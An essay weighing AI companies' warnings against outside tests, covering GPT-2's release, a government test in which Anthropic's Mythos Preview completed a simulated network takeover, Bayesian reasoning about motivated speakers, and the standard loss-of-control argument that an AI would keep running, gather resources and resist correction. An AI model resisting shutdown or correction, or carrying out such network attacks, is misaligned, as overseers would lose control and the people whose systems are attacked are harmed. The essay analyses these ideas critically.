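No one can check a prediction of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. But AI companies have also made narrower claims about the danger of particular models, and outsiders have tested some of them.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text it received. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it released only a much smaller version. Dario Amodei was then OpenAI's research director. The announcement drew a great deal of publicity, and a month later OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money.

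OpenAI released larger versions during the year. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Anyone could then use GPT-2, and no disaster followed. If the warning meant that this model would do serious harm, it was exaggerated. But OpenAI had presented its decision as an experiment in caution and said it was not sure the decision was right. The underlying worry was also reasonable, since people have used later, better models to mass-produce spam and propaganda.

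In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected companies and other organisations so that they could fix their software first, and this also brought Anthropic excellent publicity.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. One was a simulated attack on a company's network that required 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model the institute had tested before had ever completed it. The simulated network had no defenders to notice the intruder, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

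Software makers could check Anthropic's claim in another way. Mozilla reported that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But AISLE, a company that sells its own AI tools for finding flaws, reported that small open models could recognise some of Anthropic's main examples when shown the relevant code. Finding that code among millions of lines is much of the work, so AISLE's result is weaker evidence than it might seem. Still, it suggests that other models would soon have the same ability even if Anthropic kept its own model private.

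Outside tests gave little support to the fear about GPT-2 and considerable support to the claims about Mythos Preview's abilities. In both cases the company stood to gain attention, and Amodei was among those in charge. No one could have predicted from his motives which warning would hold up. The tests measured what a model can do, and a model that can break into a network may never do so without instructions.

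### How far a warning should move a listener

When somebody warns you about a danger, how much you should change your mind about whether it is real depends on how likely that person was to warn you if it was real, and how likely if it was not.

Take a speaker who would warn you with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. In 1,000 such cases the danger would be real 100 times, and the speaker would warn you in 60 of them. The speaker would also warn you in 90 of the 900 cases with no danger. So 60 of the 150 warnings would be right, and your belief should rise from 10 to 40 percent. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

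(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

If the speaker would warn you whether or not the danger was real, perhaps because fear helps sell the product, then 100 of 1,000 warnings would be right. The chance that the danger was real would still be 10 percent, as it was before the warning.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Belief after the warning |
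|---|---|---|---|
| Warns mainly about real dangers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Warns too readily | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Always warns | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Hides real dangers and advertises imaginary ones | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6% |

This explains why exposing a motive can feel like refuting a claim. Someone who trusted the speaker and raised their estimate of the danger from 10 to 40 percent should return to 10 percent on learning that the speaker would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real. That drop is large, but it only cancels the earlier rise, and gives the listener no reason to think the danger less likely than they did before the warning.

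A warning lowers the estimate only in the last row, where the speaker is more likely to warn about a danger that doesn't exist than about a real one. A debunker can conclude from Anthropic's motives that AI is safer than people thought only if Anthropic is this kind of speaker. A company could behave this way, since it might be sued over a real danger but gain publicity from an imaginary one. But Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models, which such a company would have tried to hide.

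The 0.1 in the first row also has to cover honest mistakes. Coxon's resignation makes it very unlikely that he was bluffing, but he could have resigned because he misjudged the danger. Someone who thinks AI researchers frighten one another easily should therefore use a figure higher than 0.1, even for those who gave up a fortune.

Further warnings are weaker evidence when the speakers influence one another. After one warning has raised your belief to 40 percent, a second speaker with the same track record would raise it to 80 percent if they reached the conclusion independently, but would leave it at 40 percent if they only repeated the first. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey read many of the same papers, and some people who work on AI risk share donors, so a thousand worried experts provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

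Reassurance works the same way. Suppose someone has an 80 percent chance of calling AI safe if it is safe, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Their reassurance should lower a 10 percent estimate of the danger to about 3 percent. If Huang would call AI safe in either case because he sells the chips, his reassurance should leave the estimate at 10 percent. The makers of leaded petrol gave this kind of reassurance for decades. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's share price should also discount LeCun's reassurance, since he runs an AI company.

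### Judging the argument instead of the speaker

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene molecules form a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The idea was correct, even though a daydream is not evidence in chemistry.

Who makes a claim matters when their word is the only reason to believe it. If Amodei said that an unpublished test had convinced him that AI would soon escape control, outsiders would have to decide how far to trust him. But they could examine an argument from him without trusting him. In Obsolete, Lovely similarly writes that conflicts of interest are not discrediting by themselves.

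Swoboda and colleagues summarise the usual argument for a loss of control. It is hard to specify exactly what we want from an AI, as King Midas failed to specify which things should turn to gold. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running and acquire resources, since it can't achieve much once it is switched off. If it could also improve itself until it was far more capable than people, it might successfully resist correction. Each step could be wrong, and a critic can challenge any of them without considering who has a financial interest in AI companies such as Anthropic.

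Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the predictions are too vague to test. She told reporters for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove. Her objection applies to many forecasts of doom, but less to their individual steps. For example, experimenters can test whether a model resists being switched off, though not whether it would someday take over the world.

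The same report includes a disagreement about one way AI might kill everyone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into building and releasing a deadly virus, since people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answers that having the parts of a virus is not enough, because the order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right. He says that if making a virus were that easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

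Larsen belongs to a group that exists to study such dangers, and Xing co-founded a company that builds AI for biology, so each has a reason to hold his view, but their pay doesn't affect how hard it is to assemble a virus. Xing's objection is strong against an AI that only prints out a design, but weaker against one that could guide a trained biologist through many failed attempts. Biologists can study how much such guidance helps by comparing people who work with and without an AI on harmless organisms.
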